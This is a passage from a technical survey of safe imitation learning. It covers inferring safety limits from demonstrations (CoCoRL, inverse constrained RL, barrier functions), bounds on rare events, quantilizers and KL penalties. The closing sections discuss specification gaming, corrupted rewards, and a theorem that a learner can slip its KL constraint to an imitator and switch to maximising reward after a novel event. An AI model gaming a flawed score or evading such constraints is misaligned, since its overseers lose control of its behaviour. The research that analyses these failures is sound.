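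Skalse and Abate object that the positive theorem assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have. They also point out that two rewards with nearly equal parameters can rank policies in opposite orders, and that nobody has shown how often strong log-concavity holds. These objections are sound, and Hong and colleagues concede most of them. The negative results show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. Even so, bad cases undermine a guarantee, because the learner can't tell from the demonstrations whether it is in one.

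Several groups have tried to improve the model of the expert. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a learner that knows an expert's bias can sometimes infer more from that expert than from a rational one. Wrongly assuming the noisy model did much more harm than the biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes the noisy model concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

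Fitting β to the person first is an easy remedy. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that this is useful, but that no value of β can always capture a systematic bias. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) drops the fixed model and learns the mapping from behaviour to reward, using tasks where the reward is already known. This could teach a learner that drivers follow lorries out of caution. But it instead assumes that people behave in the new task, where nobody knows the cost, as they did in the training tasks.

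## Can a learner infer the safety limits that the expert respects?

A driver may want to save time and also have to obey rules. The constrained Markov decision process from the first section represents these separately, with a task cost to minimise and safety costs to limit. Here each limit D applies to a safety cost's average total, J(π), under a policy π. The policy is safe if J(π) ≤ D for every safety cost.

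In the lorry example, the task cost could be the number of delays per trip and the safety cost the number of scrapes per trip, with the safety cost limited to 0.01. Always overtaking saves the most time but causes 0.05 scrapes per trip. The best safe policy overtakes on a fifth of trips, which brings the safety cost to exactly 0.01.

### Forbidden or merely unhelpful

Suppose the records show one driver who always follows the car ahead. A rule may forbid overtaking, or the driver may be in no hurry. Both explanations fit the records equally well, and more records of the same driver won't show which is correct.

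If the learner knows that a driver wants to save time, but the driver never overtakes even when it would be faster, the learner can conclude that something forbids overtaking. This reasoning only works for actions that would have served the driver's goal. The driver also never stops in a lay-by, but stopping wouldn't save time, so the learner can't tell whether the rules allow it. Watching people with other goals would help, since a tired driver will stop there if the rules permit.

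The problem is much easier when the learner can measure the safety cost and lacks only the limit. For example, a delivery vehicle may have sensors for battery level and temperature, but nobody has written down the safe range. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Varakantham and Cheng, 2024) uses the expert's average safety cost as the limit. Its method trains a policy as GAIL does and adds a penalty on safety cost. The penalty's weight rises while the learner's average cost exceeds the expert's and falls otherwise. A perfect copy of the expert would already meet this limit, so the penalty matters only because imitation is approximate.

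### Several safe experts

If the task cost, the safety costs and the limits are all unknown, the learner can still get a safety guarantee from several experts who have different goals but respect the same limits. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called CoCoRL. Like feature matching, CoCoRL assumes that every safety cost is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, so a policy's safety depends only on its feature totals.

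CoCoRL treats each expert's list of totals as a point in space and forms the convex hull of these points, which contains all their weighted averages. The learner may use any policy whose totals lie in the hull. Suppose the totals of policy π are the average of the experts' totals with weights λᵢ, which are non-negative and add up to one. Then for each safety cost

J(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ J(expert i) ≤ Σᵢ λᵢ D = D.

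This proves that π is safe. The argument holds for every weighted sum of the features and every limit that all the experts meet, so the learner needn't know how many limits there are. The experts must be safe, but they needn't be good at their tasks.

The same equation implies that, on each safety cost, the learner is no worse than the worst expert on that cost, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. This would be true even if some experts had broken the limits.

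| Policy | Delays per trip | Scrapes per trip | In the hull? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A always follows | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Expert B always overtakes | 0 | 0.05 | yes |
| Learner overtakes on half of trips | 0.5 | 0.025 | yes |
| Learner overtakes only when it can see a clear road | 0.5 | 0 | no |

The learner in the third row scrapes less than B but more than A, so one careless expert can weaken the guarantee. With a single expert, the hull is a point, so the learner must match that expert's totals exactly.

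CoCoRL forbids the policy in the last row, though any passenger would prefer it to the one in the third row. Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull can't be made larger without further assumptions. Its flat faces are linear inequalities on the feature totals, and the demonstrations can't rule out that these are the true safety limits. If they were, every expert would meet them and every policy outside the hull would break at least one. The policy in the last row would break a rule that delays plus twenty times scrapes must come to at least 1 per trip.

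Nobody would write such a rule, and we can exclude it using the outside knowledge that more delays or scrapes never make a trip safer. All the weights are then non-negative, so the proof also covers any policy whose totals are no higher than those of some point in the hull. This includes the policy in the last row, which has as many delays as the one in the third row and fewer scrapes. Syed and Schapire's game relies on the same kind of knowledge.

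Several experts can also show that something is forbidden, if each has the lowest task cost that the limits allow and that cost is linear in the features. Suppose driver A averages 100 km/h and driver B 120, and neither is indifferent between the two speeds. B chose 120 over 100, so B gains from speed and would gain still more at 130. Since B doesn't drive at 130, that speed must break a limit. Likewise, A gains from driving slowly, so 90 must break one. But A may simply like 100 best, in which case A's cost isn't linear in speed and the second conclusion is wrong. With more features, some policies can't be shown to be either allowed or forbidden.

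### How many runs each expert has to supply

The learner has to estimate each expert's totals from recorded runs. Lindner and colleagues state that a policy in the estimated hull exceeds no limit by more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each of k experts supplies more than

d log(mk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ))

runs, where d is the number of features and m the number of safety costs. The proof contains a slip, because it applies a standard inequality (McDiarmid's) without squaring the effect that each run can have on the estimate. A safety cost between 0 and 1 per step has a total of at most 1/(1 − γ), and a corrected calculation gives

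log(mk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²).

With 15 features, 3 safety costs, 10 experts, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and ε = 5 (out of a possible 100), the published formula requires about 190 runs from each expert, and the corrected formula requires about 1,280.

The problem is much harder when each recording comes from a different person, as is often the case. If driver B averages 0.05 scrapes per trip but scrapes the car on the one recorded trip, the recording shows one scrape, and a hull that includes this point permits up to one scrape per trip. Lindner and colleagues suggest keeping only the policies that would lie in the hull for every plausible value of the true totals. This restores exact safety with high probability, but it may leave no policies.

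### Why an inferred cost is not enough

If a learner infers one cost function that explains the expert and treats the safety limits as part of it, the policy it learns may break those limits. For example, the driver overtakes on exactly a fifth of trips because of the limit on scrapes. A learner that assumes no limits can explain this mixture only by concluding that following and overtaking have the same cost. Under that cost, always overtaking is also optimal, and it causes five times the permitted number of scrapes.

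Lindner and colleagues prove the general point with an even smaller example, in which two actions can each be taken at most half the time, so the only safe policy splits evenly between them. Without limits, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but here both deterministic policies are unsafe. An entropy bonus would work for this example because it makes a learner choose evenly between actions with equal costs. It doesn't help once the learner adds the inferred cost to a new task cost that favors one action, because the learner then chooses that action more than half the time.

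They also show that one shared penalty may be unable to explain two experts. Say the first expert's task makes the two actions equally good and the second's favours one of them, but both experts must split evenly between the actions. The penalty would then have to be the same for both actions to explain the first expert, and different to explain the second. The game described below avoids this problem by allowing a different multiple of the penalty for each task.

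### CoCoRL in simulation

The 2024 experiments began with 10 × 10 grids that had 20 possible goals and 10 cells with limits on how often the agent could visit them. CoCoRL returned safe policies throughout, and they approached the best safe policy as it received more demonstrations. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning all failed to find safe policies, even the one that knew the experts' task rewards.

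An idealised imitator that stored the experts' policies and picked the best one for each new task did exactly as well as CoCoRL on the same grid. The two match whenever the new task's cost is a weighted sum of the same features, because the lowest cost over the hull then always occurs at a corner, and every corner corresponds to one of the experts' policies.

CoCoRL has an advantage over imitation when the environment changes. Lindner and colleagues trained both on a grid where actions sometimes misfired and tested them on one where every action worked. The imitator became unsafe, but CoCoRL stayed safe because it restricts the feature totals in the new environment instead of copying actions. In the rain, for example, overtaking on a fraction q of trips gives 1 − q delays and 0.2q scrapes. The hull of experts A and B allows only 0.05q scrapes for that many delays, so q has to be zero and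 the learner follows the lorry. A copy of B would scrape on a fifth of trips. But if both experts had overtaken at least half the time on the dry road, no policy in the rain would lie in the hull, so the learner would have no policy it was allowed to use.

The second test was a simulated four-way intersection, with limits on speed, distance to other cars and similar quantities. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When its optimiser found no policy within the hull, a default controller kept the car still before the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward. CoCoRL stayed safe when it had to go straight after seeing only left and right turns, and when aggressive drivers replaced the cautious ones it had trained with. The methods based on inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes but ignored limits that conflicted with the task, such as speed limits. The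 idealised imitator beat CoCoRL on the original tasks.

### Finding forbidden actions when the task is known

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning resolves the ambiguity in the first way, by assuming that the learner knows the task cost. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this assumption to distinguish it from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The approach goes back to *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), which looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. In its model, the expert never takes a forbidden trajectory and picks each permitted one with probability proportional to exp(−β × task cost).

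*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The lower one is shorter, but a lion occupies it in the real world and not in the simulator where the learner trains. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. Suppose the lower bridge has a cost of 1, the upper bridge 3 and a ford further upstream 5, with β = 1.

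| What the learner forbids | Probability that the expert takes the upper bridge |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 |
| The ford | 0.12 |
| The lower bridge | 0.88 |
| The lower bridge and the ford | 1 |

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds constraints one at a time, choosing whichever most raises the probability of the demonstrations, so it starts by forbidding the lower bridge. But forbidding the ford raises the probability a little further, as does forbidding anything else the expert could have done but didn't. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual remedy, a penalty on the number of constraints.

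The learner's conclusion about the ford also depends heavily on its model of the expert. With the lower bridge closed, the model predicts that an expert who is free to use the ford does so on 12% of trips. Such an expert would make ten trips without using it 28% of the time, so ten trips are weak evidence that the ford is forbidden. Fifty trips without it would happen only 0.2% of the time. But a real expert may never choose such a long route even when it is allowed, and after fifty trips the learner would wrongly conclude that the ford is forbidden.

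Checking constraints one by one is impractical in large environments, so Anwar and colleagues train a neural network that rates each state-action pair from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). They alternate between training a policy that respects the current ratings and adjusting the ratings to favour the expert's trajectories over the policy's. A penalty pushes the ratings towards 1, so the network forbids as little as possible. They report that the learned constraints also work for agents with different bodies or tasks.

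### A game with a bound relative to the expert

These likelihood methods find the constraint that best explains the data, but this doesn't by itself limit the learner's risk. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) obtains a limit on that risk from a game between the learner and an opponent. The learner knows the task cost and a class of possible safety costs that contains the true one, c*. In each round, the learner finds the policy with the lowest task cost whose safety cost, under the current candidate, is no higher than the expert's. The opponent then picks a new candidate under which the policies so far compare badly with the expert.

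Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

safety cost of learner ≤ safety cost of expert + ε̄T,

with a task cost no higher than the expert's. T is the length of a run. The number ε̄ is the opponent's regret, meaning how much more excess per step the best single candidate would have found than the opponent's actual choices did, averaged over the rounds. It goes to zero as the rounds accumulate.

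The task half of the result follows directly because the expert's own policy meets the limit in every round. The safety half follows from the opponent's regret. In each round, the learner's excess over the expert is at most zero under that round's candidate. Since the opponent's regret is ε̄ per step, the learner's average excess under any fixed candidate, including c*, is at most ε̄T. At least one of the learner's policies must therefore have an excess of at most ε̄T under c*.

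Which policy meets the bound depends on the unknown cost, as in Syed and Schapire's game. Kim and colleagues choose a constraint by its performance on validation data. Drawing one of the policies at random before each run would instead make the bound hold for every candidate cost in the class at once. This would guarantee that the learner is no riskier than the expert on average safety cost, even when the expert is imperfect. The guarantee assumes that the expert's averages are known exactly and that every round is solved exactly.

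The guarantee doesn't prevent the learner from being too cautious. With an entropy bonus, the learner visits every reachable state at least occasionally, so the opponent gains by penalising every state the expert never visited. These penalties do little harm on the original task but can block harmless routes on a new one.

### What several tasks add

Kim and colleagues therefore extend the game to several tasks with different known goals and one shared safety cost. They allow only candidate costs under which every expert is safe. If one expert passes through a corridor, the learner can't treat it as forbidden merely because the other experts had no reason to go there.

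They tested this in 2023 with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through at a safety cost. On a 10 × 10 map of the maze, a learner trained on one task wrongly marked 15 of the 64 open cells as walls, which blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten learners separately and combining their maps didn't help. The joint method's map matched the true maze in all 100 cells.

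Ten tasks were enough for this maze, but the general theory requires one expert for each state-action pair to identify the safety cost exactly, which means 400 experts for a 10 × 10 grid with four actions. Each expert must be optimal, its safety limit must actually restrict its behavior, and its occupancy measure must not be a mixture of the others'.

A weaker theorem covers new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. Leaving out constants, it requires log(M/δ)·(2T/ε)² tasks, where M is the number of candidate safety costs and ε is the permitted error in each candidate's average excess. For runs of T = 100 steps, ε = 10, M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, that is about 4,000 tasks. The bound also averages over tasks, so a learner can be riskier than the expert on one task if it is safer on others.

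Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL forces the learner to replay what the experts did, which may be very poor on a new task. The corner argument supports them when the task cost uses the same features and the environment is unchanged. Their own method gives the learner more freedom, but it assumes that the task costs are known and that the chosen class of safety costs contains the true one. If that class covers only the robot's position and the real danger is its speed, the learner may be much less safe than the expert. CoCoRL depends on its list of features in the same way, but it doesn't require guessing which costs over those features matter. For a car with passengers, losing some usefulness seems better than losing safety, as long as standing still is actually safe.

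### Learning limits from safe data and guesses

The most recent work tries to infer the limits from safe demonstrations alone. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, criticise inverse constrained reinforcement learning because it often needs risky exploration and offers few guarantees that the recovered constraint is accurate. Their method learns a model of the environment from the demonstrations and uses it to generate nearby trajectories with a higher task reward. An optimal expert would have chosen these trajectories if they were allowed, so the method treats them as artificial examples of unsafe behaviour. The paper analyses how errors in the environment model affect the recovered constraint, but this analysis does not cover how risky the learner is compared with the expert.

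*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that doesn't try to recover the constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that multiplying ratings along a trajectory, as Anwar and colleagues do, is too strict, because a trajectory of 100 steps rated 0.99 each gets only 0.37. SafeQIL instead judges single states, using a classifier that estimates the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations. The learner receives the task reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones. The method also uses values from the demonstrations to cap the value of actions in unfamiliar states.

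Their theorem shows that undemonstrated actions have values no higher than demonstrated ones if every state is classified as either safe or unsafe, with nothing in between. The theorem applies to the learner's own value estimates, so it doesn't limit how far the learner's safety cost can exceed the expert's. In the tests, each method learned from 40 human demonstrations per task. The table shows average safety costs over three training runs for their method, a learner with no constraints, and VICRL, a variational version of inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The last two columns show task rewards, so higher is better.

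| Task | No constraints: safety cost | VICRL: safety cost | SafeQIL: safety cost | SafeQIL: reward | Human: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49 | 63 | 34 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 392 | 5 | 29 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299 | 35 | 70 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push a box | 245 | 56 | 57 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

The human demonstrators had a safety cost of zero on all four tasks, so SafeQIL is much less safe than its experts, though much safer than a learner with no constraints. VICRL had lower safety costs than SafeQIL on three tasks but much lower rewards on two of them. In a further test on the first task, removing the cap lowered SafeQIL's average safety cost from 34 to 29 but made the results vary more between training runs. The cap seems to make training steadier, but there is no sign that it makes the average policy safer.

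### Adding examples of unsafe behaviour

Recordings of people breaking the rules, such as drivers running red lights, give direct evidence of what is forbidden. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses a small set of these unsafe trajectories and a large mixed set of trajectories that achieve the task with varying degrees of safety. Neither set has reward or cost labels. OSIL fits a cost function that gives the unsafe trajectories higher total costs than the mixed ones. It then clones the behaviour in the mixed set while penalising actions that lead to high cost under this function.

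The accompanying theorem bounds how far the learner's task reward can fall below that of the policy behind the mixed data, but it doesn't bound the safety cost. In addition, the learned cost measures how closely behavior resembles the unsafe examples, so a limit on it doesn't guarantee a limit on real collisions.

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three with obstacles, and trained it five times on each. Averaged over the tasks, its policies were nearly 2.8 times safer than those of the best competing method. Their safety was close to that of a method trained with the true rewards and costs. OSIL also did well on the average cost of the worst 20% of runs, which few papers on learned constraints report. Its safety declined as the number of unsafe examples was cut from 50 to 5. The mixed data contain unsafe runs, so there is no safe expert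 to compare OSIL with.

### Barrier functions

Control engineers keep a system safe in a different way, using a barrier function h that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller may not let h fall too quickly. In the simplest version, each step must satisfy h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) h(current state), with κ between 0 and 1. If h is the distance to a wall and κ = 0.2, a robot 10 metres away must still be at least 8 metres away after one step and 6.4 after two, so it can keep approaching the wall but never reach it.

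*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) learns h from demonstrations that show states but no actions. It replaces the classifier in methods such as GAIL with a score for the margin by which each step satisfies the barrier condition. Training raises the score on the expert's steps and lowers it on the learner's, on the assumption that the expert's states are safe and the learner's are unsafe. That assumption becomes less true as the learner improves, because a learner that matches the expert visits the same states.

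A true barrier function would guarantee safety in every run, which is a stronger guarantee than any bound on averages. But training only encourages the learned h to have the right signs. Nothing checks that the condition holds everywhere or that h is negative wherever there is real danger. The paper proves no bound relative to the expert, so the evidence is experimental. Vishwakarma and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on a small robot car among obstacles absent from the demonstrations. MPAIL is an imitation method that plans ahead with a model.

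| Method | Collisions in 20 trials | Trials that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 10 | 0 |
| GAIL with barrier function | 0 | 1 |
| MPAIL | 6 | 0 |
| MPAIL with barrier function | 0 | 13 |

The second row shows another robot that is safe but rarely completes its task. Vishwakarma and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulator and the real car and to the lack of planning. They also acknowledge that the barrier can become too cautious when the demonstrations cover only a few of the valid ways to do a task. Twenty trials is also a small sample for judging safety, because a car that collides on 13% of trials would have about a 6% chance of getting through twenty without a collision.

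## Do events that are rare under the expert stay rare under the learner?

A learner that infers safety limits can get them wrong. If it instead stays so close to the expert that no event becomes much more likely, nobody has to specify which events are bad, or how bad. The bounds on average cost needed a largest possible total cost, C_max, because a small difference in behaviour may be harmless if the worst outcome costs 15 but ruinous if it costs a billion. A bound on the probability of an event doesn't depend on C_max, and it covers every cost function because "total cost above z" is itself an event.

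### Runs that restart

Suppose each trip starts afresh. Let P_E(B) and P_L(B) be the probabilities that a whole trajectory of the expert or the learner falls in some set B, such as all trajectories with a collision. By definition, no event's probability can differ by more than the total variation distance TV between the two distributions over trajectories, so

P_L(B) ≤ P_E(B) + TV.

If the total variation distance between the expert's and learner's distributions is 0.01, an event with probability 0.001 under the expert has probability at most 0.011 under the learner. But the probability of a one-in-a-billion event can rise to about 0.01, making it ten million times as likely. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) argue in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that such an increase should worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%, because people keep devastating events very unlikely.

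The Hellinger distance H gives a better bound for events that the expert never causes. Its square is

H² = ½ Σ (√P_L(τ) − √P_E(τ))²,

summed over all trajectories τ. No term is negative, so leaving out the trajectories outside B can only make the sum smaller. Inside B, P_E(τ) is zero and each term is just P_L(τ). Hence H² ≥ ½ P_L(B), or P_L(B) ≤ 2H². If the expert causes B with probability p, the triangle inequality gives P_L(B) ≤ (√p + √2·H)².

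Foster and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss yields a squared Hellinger distance between learner and expert of at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 14,000 demonstrations, this limit is 0.0024. An event the expert never causes then has a probability of at most 0.005 under the learner, although the total variation distance could still be 0.07. Lowering the bound on the event's probability to one in a million would take about 67 million demonstrations.

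### A world that never restarts

These bounds treat the demonstrations as independent runs of the same task. That assumption holds for a learner that gets a new car after every crash, but not for one that has only one car. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give the example of a sales representative writing to potential clients, where a relationship can't be restarted and no simulation could anticipate what all the clients need.

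Their learner keeps a posterior over a list of candidate policies for the expert, rather than over costs, and updates it whenever it sees the expert act. The expert's policy and the environment may both depend on the whole history.

At each step, the learner ranks the candidates by posterior probability. It keeps each candidate whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that candidate and all those ranked above it. For example, if α = 0.1 and the candidates have probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, it keeps the first two. For each action, it then takes the lowest probability that any kept candidate gives to that action.

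Suppose one kept candidate follows the lorry with probability 0.9 and overtakes with probability 0.1, while the other follows with probability 0.6 and overtakes with probability 0.4. The learner takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities, so it follows with probability 0.6 and overtakes with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability, θ = 0.3, it hands the decision to the expert. θ shrinks as the candidates' probabilities get closer.

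Let A be the number of actions and w the prior probability of the expert's true policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that over the learner's whole life

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ s, where s = A(24/w + 12)/α³.

So θ tends to zero, but the learner may never stop querying. If θ fell as 1/√t, its cubes would sum to 2.6, but the learner would still make about 2,000 queries in its first million steps.

They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy stays among the kept candidates forever. While it does, the lowest probability any of them gives an action can't exceed the expert's. The learner may also take that action through a query, which adds θ times the expert's probability, so each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the expert. These factors multiply over a run.

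The factors depend on how often the learner queries, and the bound on queries holds only on average. An unlikely event could coincide with unusually many queries, so the final theorem is weaker than a fixed factor. Let p be the probability of an event within t steps if the expert acts throughout. Let P be the probability that it happens under the learner while the true policy stays among the kept candidates. With R = t²s/(27p), the theorem on preserving unlikeliness states that

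P ≤ t²s / (log R − 3 log log(1 + R^(1/3)))³.

The proof contains an inequality that is easier to read, P · exp(−(t²s/P)^(1/3)) ≤ p. P goes to zero as p does, but only about as fast as 1/log³(1/p).

With 2 actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.1, s is 120,000. For 10 steps, t²s is 12 million, and its cube root is 229. The bound therefore falls below 1 only if p is below about e⁻²²⁹, or roughly 10⁻⁹⁹, which is less likely than any event people worry about on a road.

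For a run this short, multiplying the factors directly gives a much better bound. Since θ never exceeds 1, each factor is at most 2, and ten of them multiply to at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An event with a one-in-a-million chance under the expert therefore has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance under the learner. The theorem improves on the 2ᵗ bound only after about 360,000 steps, when both bounds are informative only for events with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁰⁰⁰. The theorem establishes that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely over a run of any fixed length, without requiring restarts or a cap on how bad the events are, but it does not provide a usable limit on ordinary accidents.

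The method gives stronger protection against things the expert never does. If p is zero, multiplying it by any factors leaves it zero, so the learner never does them either while the true policy stays among the kept candidates. The chance that the learner ever does one of them is at most α/w, which is 0.2 in the example. The same 0.2 must be added to the bounds on P to cover the runs in which the true policy drops out. A smaller α reduces α/w but leads to more queries.

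These results require the expert's exact policy to be on the list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is unrealistic in many settings, and that they have no general advice on estimating w, which the designer needs to choose α. The comparison with the expert also requires that neither the environment nor the expert reacts to who chose an action. A pedestrian who steps back on seeing an empty driver's seat violates this condition. The expert must also be available whenever the learner queries them.

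In a toy test, a travel agent picks restaurants for three clients. For each request, the agent answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants "yes" to each question with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 candidate policies. A client quits when the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the client's own.

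With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the learner made about 487 queries on average in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Requests arrive on three eighths of the steps, so the agent had to handle about 4% of them. The theorem's bound on queries is far too loose to be useful here, because s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The results are an encouraging sign that the method might work in practice, but the test was set up so that the true policy was on the list.

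### Sampling from the best of what the expert does

A learner can also accept a fixed increase in risk in exchange for better performance. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to do this, called a quantilizer, in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as what a human would do. It ranks the actions by a score, such as journey time, and picks at random from the best fraction q of the distribution.

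Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, and every other action gets probability zero. The probability of any event that results from the actions therefore rises by at most a factor of 1/q, and so does the average of any cost that is never negative. If one human trip in a thousand ends in a collision, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 collides on at most one trip in a hundred. It reaches that rate if all the human collisions happen on the fastest tenth of trips.

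Taylor also shows that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher average score. A guarantee for every non-negative cost includes costs that penalise a single action, so it caps each action's probability at 1/q times its probability under the trusted policy. The learner scores highest under these caps by giving each action its maximum probability, starting with the best action, until the total reaches 1. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests a simpler method, which is to draw N actions from the trusted policy and take the best. This gives the same factor when N = 1/q, because an action can be chosen only if it is drawn at least once, so its probability rises at most N times.

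The condition that the cost is never negative is important. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers a score that omits part of what matters. Translated into costs, suppose this hidden part averages k in the demonstrations and can be as low as −c. Adding c makes it non-negative, so the factor 1/q applies to k + c, and the quantilizer's average hidden cost is at most

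k/q + c(1 − q)/q.

With k = 1, c = 5 and q = 0.1, that is 55. The demonstrators' average may be low only because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and the quantilizer may keep the harms and lose the benefits. If the hidden benefits have no limit, there is no guarantee.

In 2019 Carey tested quantilizers on a car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a flawed score. On all three tasks, quantilizers beat a reinforcement learner that maximised the flawed score. Compared with plain imitation, they did substantially better only on the hopping robot with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the car and on pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied.

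*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation as a safeguard because it weakens an agent's planning and execution alike, significantly reducing performance. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent plans, which does not reduce its performance on short tasks.

### Imperfect imitators and step-by-step choices

The factor 1/q is relative to the base distribution. If the base is a learned imitator, its mistakes become part of what the quantilizer samples from. Suppose the imitator's distribution over trips is within total variation distance ε of the expert's. It then gives an event of probability p at most p + ε, and the quantilizer gives it at most

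(p + ε)/q.

With p = 0.001, ε = 0.02 and q = 0.1, the bound is 0.21, compared with 0.01 for a perfect imitator. The bound is reached when all the imitator's errors fall in its best-scoring tenth, and many of them may well fall there. For example, if the score is journey time, an imitator that wrongly assigns some probability to driving on the hard shoulder will produce some very fast trips. To lower the bound to 0.02, the imitation error would have to be 0.001, equal to p.

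Carey points to two related gaps between the theorem and practice. The learner has only samples from the demonstrators' distribution, and the policy it trains only approximates the quantilizer.

The guarantee also weakens quickly if the quantilizer makes a separate choice at every step, because the factors multiply. Suppose a driver meets ten lorries on a trip and overtakes each independently with probability one half, and the engine overheats only if the car overtakes all ten. The driver's engine overheats on one trip in 1,024. A learner that picks from the faster half of the options at each lorry always overtakes, so its engine overheats on every trip, an increase by a factor of 2¹⁰ rather than 2. With q = 0.1, ten choices could raise a probability by a factor of up to ten billion. Keeping the total factor at 10 would require a q of about 0.79 at each step, which leaves little room for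 improvement.

A quantilizer that ranks whole trips and picks from the faster half would overheat the engine on at most 2 trips in 1,024. But most tasks have far too many possible trips to rank. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for choosing a whole policy in a finite Markov decision process. The unknown cost must be a penalty term in the reward rather than an arbitrary cost, a setting that generalises repeated choices with independent costs. Overheating after ten overtakes in a row can be written as such a penalty only if the state records the earlier overtakes.

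Choosing among whole policies doesn't help if the base distribution is already risky. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an environment where one state reports a falsely high reward and many routes lead to it. A policy chosen at random from the high-scoring ones will therefore probably go to that state. The paper avoids this by requiring the candidate policies to collect their reward in separate sets of states. In the simple case where the agent can stay in any state it likes and at most 0.1% of states report false rewards, the long-run loss is at most about 0.06 per step out of a possible 1. The general version is impractical because it needs the value of every memoryless policy.

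### Staying close to a learned imitator

Developers of language models commonly use a softer constraint. They train the model by reinforcement learning but limit or penalise its KL divergence from a base model, which has learned to predict human text. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* connects the two approaches through a family of penalties. The KL divergence, at one end, averages the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's. The penalty at the other end depends on the largest such ratio, which a quantilizer limits.

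The difference is large for rare events. For each limit, the table gives an upper bound on an event's probability under a learner that stays within that limit of the expert, assuming no imitation error. The quantilizer ranks whole runs. A nat is the unit of KL divergence computed with natural logarithms.

| Limit on the learner | Expert: never | Expert: one in a million | Expert: one in a thousand |
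|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Squared Hellinger distance of 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.017 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence of 10 nats | 0 | 0.76 | 1 |

If a learner always brings about an event that has probability p under the base, and otherwise behaves like the base, its KL divergence from the base is log(1/p). A learner with a budget of 10 nats can make any event certain if its probability under the base is at least e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,026. But no finite budget allows an event that has zero probability under the base.

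*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this last protection disappears when the base is a learned imitator. Training keeps KL(expert, imitator) small and the constraint keeps KL(learner, imitator) small, but neither limits KL(learner, expert). Suppose the expert never overtakes on a bend and the imitator does so 1% of the time. A learner that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the expert.

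The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that assigns prior weight to every computable policy, with more weight on shorter programs. For each policy, there is a second that behaves identically until some event first happens, then switches to maximising the reward. If describing this switch takes Δ extra bits, the second policy has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of the first. Both make the same predictions until the event occurs, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. Once it occurs, the learner can switch to maximising the reward while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator to at most Δ bits, even if no human would act that way.

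More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

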